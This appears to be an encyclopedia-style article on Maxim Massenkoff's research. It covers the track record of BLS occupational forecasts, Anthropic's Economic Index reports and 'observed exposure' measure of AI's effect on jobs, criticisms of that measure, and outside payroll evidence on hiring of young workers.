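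In *Replication of Wage stagnation and the decline of standardized pay rates*, Soulage repeated the analysis for a labor economics class, and the result held up. Almost all of the wage decline came from employers that had paid everyone in a job the same rate, rather than from those that had paid by seniority.

### The record of official job forecasts

Massenkoff's sole-authored 2025 working paper, "How predictable is job destruction? Evidence from the Occupational Outlook", tests the job forecasts of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the Occupational Outlook Handbook. The government produced the first Outlook in 1946 to help returning veterans choose careers. Massenkoff said on The Indicator from Planet Money (*Which jobs are future-proofed?*, 2026) that developments in AI had made him curious how good career advice based on such forecasts would be.

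He collected the handbook's forecasts from the 1940s through the 1990s and compared them with what happened to each occupation. The handbook predicted more demand for archaeologists because highway construction would dig up artifacts, and less for barbers because men were wearing their hair long. It was too optimistic about telegraph operators, predicting that their employment would probably not fall sharply enough to cause heavy layoffs.

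Overall, the forecasts did well. The third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57 percent over two decades, while the third with the worst outlook grew by 12 percent. But much of that success came from trends already under way. Assuming that each occupation would keep growing at its recent rate would have worked almost as well, though Massenkoff said that the official outlook "wins out a little bit". He and Peter McCrory were more critical in a March 2026 Anthropic paper, which also uses current BLS projections to check a new measure of AI exposure. They wrote that the forecasts have "added little predictive value" beyond past trends.

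The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own evaluations of its projections show mixed results. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency correctly predicted whether employment would rise or fall for 86 percent of occupational groups between 2014 and 2024. That is a fairly easy test, since a forecaster who predicts growth for every job will often be right while the economy is expanding. For 2008 to 2018, the agency reports that it correctly projected which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole only 52 percent of the time.

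The size of a change is harder to predict than its direction. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the BLS has underestimated the total shift in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, but it rose by 553 percent. A BLS economist told The Indicator that historical data cannot reveal trends that have not yet appeared in them, and gave AI as an example. Her team uses its own research and judgment to adjust the projections for such changes.

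## Measuring AI use and its effect on jobs at Anthropic

Massenkoff's first published work at Anthropic was *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, which he led with Ruth Appel and Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist. *Economic primitives* added five basic measures, or "primitives", to the existing data on tasks, automation and augmentation (Anthropic, 2026): how complex the task was, how much education the request and the answer required, whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal, how many decisions the user left to Claude, and whether Claude succeeded.

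The sample was a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat product, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All of it came from one week in November 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude answer set questions about each record instead of reading it themselves. For Claude.ai, they compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations they had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. They consider the measures right in direction but not exact.

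Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 49 percent of API records. A chat gives the user several chances to make corrections, while each API record was a single request and reply. Longer tasks failed more often. In the API data, the success rate fell to 50 percent for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. These rates cover only tasks that users thought worth trying with Claude.

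Anthropic had earlier estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. When the researchers discounted the time saved on each task by its success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data. It fell further, to between 0.6 and 0.8, when they assumed that workers can't easily substitute one task for another, because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up then limit the gains for the whole job.

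Anthropic (2026) published the next edition, *Learning curves*, on March 24. Massenkoff is the first of its three lead authors, with Eva Lyubich and McCrory, and Appel is a coauthor. *Learning curves* examines whether people get better at using Claude, using a sample of one million conversations from both Claude.ai and the API, taken from February 5 to 12. On Claude.ai, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users.

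Experienced users might bring easier tasks, so the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as building a financial model of a company. The advantage shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points once they also accounted for the choice of AI model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

The rest may be due to practice, or to the kind of person who signs up early and stays. People who had tried Claude a year before and found it useless had left, so they were not in the sample. The study compares different people in the same week rather than following the same people as they gain experience, so it can't separate these explanations. The report acknowledges both problems. It also found that experienced users hand over whole tasks less often than newcomers, contrary to what Anthropic had suggested a year earlier.

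### Observed exposure

The Index describes what people do with Claude, but not what happens to workers whose tasks Claude can do. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) addressed this in *Labor market impacts of AI*, published on March 5. Their main contribution is a measure called observed exposure.

They start with the tasks that O*NET lists for about 800 occupations. Each task has a theoretical exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software built around it to do so, and 0 otherwise. The scores reflect what models could do in early 2023.

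A task can score high even if no one uses AI for it. Authorizing drug refills scores 1, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits or the need for a person to check the result can prevent the use of AI for a feasible task. So they count a task as covered only if it is theoretically feasible and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. The usage data come from the Index samples of August and November 2025.

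Covered tasks get full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentation, because Massenkoff and McCrory expect automation to affect jobs more. Finally, they average across the occupation's tasks according to how much time each one takes. In simplified notation:

observed exposure = Σₜ wₜ · cₜ · aₜ

Here wₜ is the share of working time spent on task *t*, cₜ is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if not, and aₜ is 1 for automation and 0.5 for augmentation.

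Suppose an insurance clerk spends 50 percent of the day entering claims, 30 percent writing letters and 20 percent inspecting damaged goods. Businesses have automated claims entry with Claude, people typically draft such letters together with Claude, and Claude can't inspect the goods. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, or 65 percent.

A task counts as covered once it appears often enough in the Claude data, even if many clerks still do it by hand, so the 65 percent score for insurance clerks doesn't mean that AI does 65 percent of their work. Because tasks that people do together with Claude get half weight, an occupation in which people did every task that way would score only 50 percent.

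In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Much of the gap is work that AI could speed up but that rarely appears in the Claude data, and some comes from the half weight. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have none. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

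To check the measure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, a link they call "slight". They found no such link with theoretical exposure alone. The projections are an odd test for Massenkoff to rely on, because his own study of past forecasts found that they barely improved on extending recent trends. The agreement shows that the measure matches informed opinion among government analysts about which jobs are at risk, but it doesn't show that this opinion is right.

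### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one, whereas a fall in job advertisements may do little harm if openings in related work increase. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, which asks unemployed people about their last job. They used a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether unemployment had risen among the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to workers with no exposure, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

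They found no clear rise. The estimate was slightly above zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. The result held when they varied the cutoff for "most exposed" from the top half of workers to the top 5 percent, and when they used unemployment insurance claims instead of the survey.

The test can detect a rise of roughly 1 percentage point in unemployment among exposed workers relative to unexposed workers. If unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3 to 6 percent, as the national rate doubled in the Great Recession, the test should detect it. It could easily miss a rise from 3 to 3.5 percent, although that would mean one-sixth more unemployed people in that group. It would also miss any harm AI did equally to exposed and unexposed workers.

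The same shock can affect the two groups differently. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who are more likely to work in person. The two groups' trends have been similar since then, but if something unrelated to AI hurt low-paid workers after 2022, it could have hidden harm from AI to the exposed group.

Average exposure may also be the wrong measure. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which AI may affect employment only once it reaches every task in a job. If so, the insurance clerk is safe as long as someone has to inspect the damaged goods, and a score of 65 percent is a poor guide to the risk. They use the average for simplicity, assuming that large effects will reach the most exposed workers first.

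Young people who aren't hired may, for example, stay in school rather than become unemployed, so Massenkoff and McCrory tracked how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In unexposed occupations, the rate held steady at about 2 percent a month. In the most exposed occupations, it began to fall behind in 2024 and averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

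They describe the 14 percent figure as "just barely statistically significant". The young people who weren't hired may have kept the jobs they had or found other work, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Anthropic corrected the chart of these results on March 8, three days after publication, because it had swapped the labels of the exposed and unexposed groups, according to TechInformed. The correction did not change the 14 percent estimate.

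### Claude's users and the workforce

Observed exposure covers only Claude, so if accountants do the same work with ChatGPT, their score doesn't rise. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, examine how much this matters. Computer and mathematical occupations generate 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use, but account for 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of the workforce and generate 0.7 percent of conversations.

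Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut built ten versions of a measure like Massenkoff and McCrory's, changing only the source of the usage data. They then used a government survey with 13.1 million records to estimate how employment in more exposed occupations had changed after 2022. The estimates showed a decline when they used Claude's consumer data but an increase when they used its business data. The estimated decline was also almost twice as large with the latest release of the consumer data as with the earliest.

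They also adjusted the scores so that each occupation counted according to its share of the workforce instead of its share of Claude use. This weakened the relationship between the scores and the government's job projections by 45 percent. In the employment analysis, the adjustment removed 93 percent of the estimated effect for the Claude-based measure but only 42 percent for one based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce.

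These percentages may not carry over exactly to the published measure. Yin and Ogut weight theoretical exposure by each occupation's share of conversations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory describe a threshold of use beyond which more conversations don't increase a task's coverage. The threshold should limit the effect of Claude having so many programmers among its users, but tasks in occupations whose members rarely use Claude may never reach it.

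The criticism weakens the check against job projections more than it weakens the unemployment result. If some heavily exposed workers are in the wrong group, the comparison will usually understate an effect of AI, so the lack of a clear rise in unemployment is less reassuring than it looks. But Yin and Ogut show that the errors follow a pattern, so it is uncertain whether the comparison understates or overstates the effect.

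Usage data also change what "exposure" means. Theoretical exposure describes a task and stays the same until models improve or someone rates the task again, but observed exposure can also change because Anthropic launches a product. *Learning curves* reports that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, partly through Claude Code, the company's programming tool. API use tends to be more automated, so this shift can raise programmers' scores even if AI does no more of their work. Massenkoff and his coauthors expect such a move to signal that jobs will change sooner. This is plausible, but the measure can't distinguish a change in the work from a change in the software people use for it. The logs also don't track workers who have lost their jobs. Yin and Ogut conclude that such data are better at showing how AI helps its users than whom it replaces.

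There is no known reply from Massenkoff or McCrory. In their paper, they acknowledge "judgment calls" at every step, such as how much use is enough and how much more automation should count than augmentation. They report that other choices barely change the ranking of occupations. But those alternatives still rely on Claude data, so they don't answer Yin and Ogut. They also say the method could incorporate usage data from other sources, which would be a more direct response.

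In a June 2026 Index report, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, though the two measures rose together across occupations. This gap doesn't show that observed exposure is too low, because the question was about what AI could do, not what people use it for, and the survey mainly reached people who use Claude often.

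### An employer's interest

Anthropic sells the product whose effects its economists measure, and it could benefit whether they find large effects or small ones. Evidence of large effects would advertise Claude's abilities, while evidence that few people have lost work could reduce pressure for regulation. In Fortune's *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, Angelo (2026) anticipated that readers might suspect "an AI company talking their book", and answered that people outside the industry, including a Federal Reserve governor, had described similar risks. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on Claude's effect on the labor market, told TIME that the company might seem to be "speaking out of both sides of our mouths", according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

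In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Massenkoff and McCrory found little sign of this so far. Their paper includes a chart with observed exposure in red and theoretical exposure in blue, and predicts that "the red area will grow to cover the blue", but the study doesn't test this prediction. Anthropic has cited the study in a policy paper that warns AI may become a general substitute for human labor.

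The work is easier to trust because Massenkoff and McCrory set out their method before any large effect had appeared, which makes it harder to choose a convenient measure later. The employment data also come from the government, and Anthropic has published the exposure scores for every task and job. But outsiders can't read the underlying conversations, so they have to trust how Claude sorted them. Massenkoff and McCrory thank four economists for feedback, including Massenkoff's longtime coauthors Evan Rose and Nathan Wilmers, and Martha Gimbel, who led a separate Yale study that found unremarkable changes in the mix of jobs.

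McCrory spoke publicly about the conflict in September 2026, when he told a Harvard forum that his team was trying to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Massenkoff is not known to have made a comparable statement or commented on Amodei's forecasts.

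### Evidence since March

Researchers outside Anthropic provide a stronger check. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The August 2026 version, with data through June, found no widespread job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it had grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

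Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found the same pattern, though the 19 percent refers to how many people have jobs and the 14 percent to how many start one. The payroll study also has far more data on this group. Erik Brynjolfsson and his coauthors note that sources like the Current Population Survey either lack the necessary detail or are too imprecise for young workers in exposed jobs.

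Their main estimate uses Eloundou's theoretical scores, so it doesn't depend on who uses Claude. They also used the Economic Index, which does depend on who uses Claude, to separate automation from augmentation. They found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. This supports Massenkoff and McCrory's decision to give automation more weight, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because it uses the same company's logs.

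Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

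McCrory updated the unemployment analysis in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that unemployment among the most exposed workers had still not risen relative to that of other workers, although hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened over the past year. McCrory also predicted in his own essay that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within the next twelve months, a forecast Massenkoff has not publicly endorsed.
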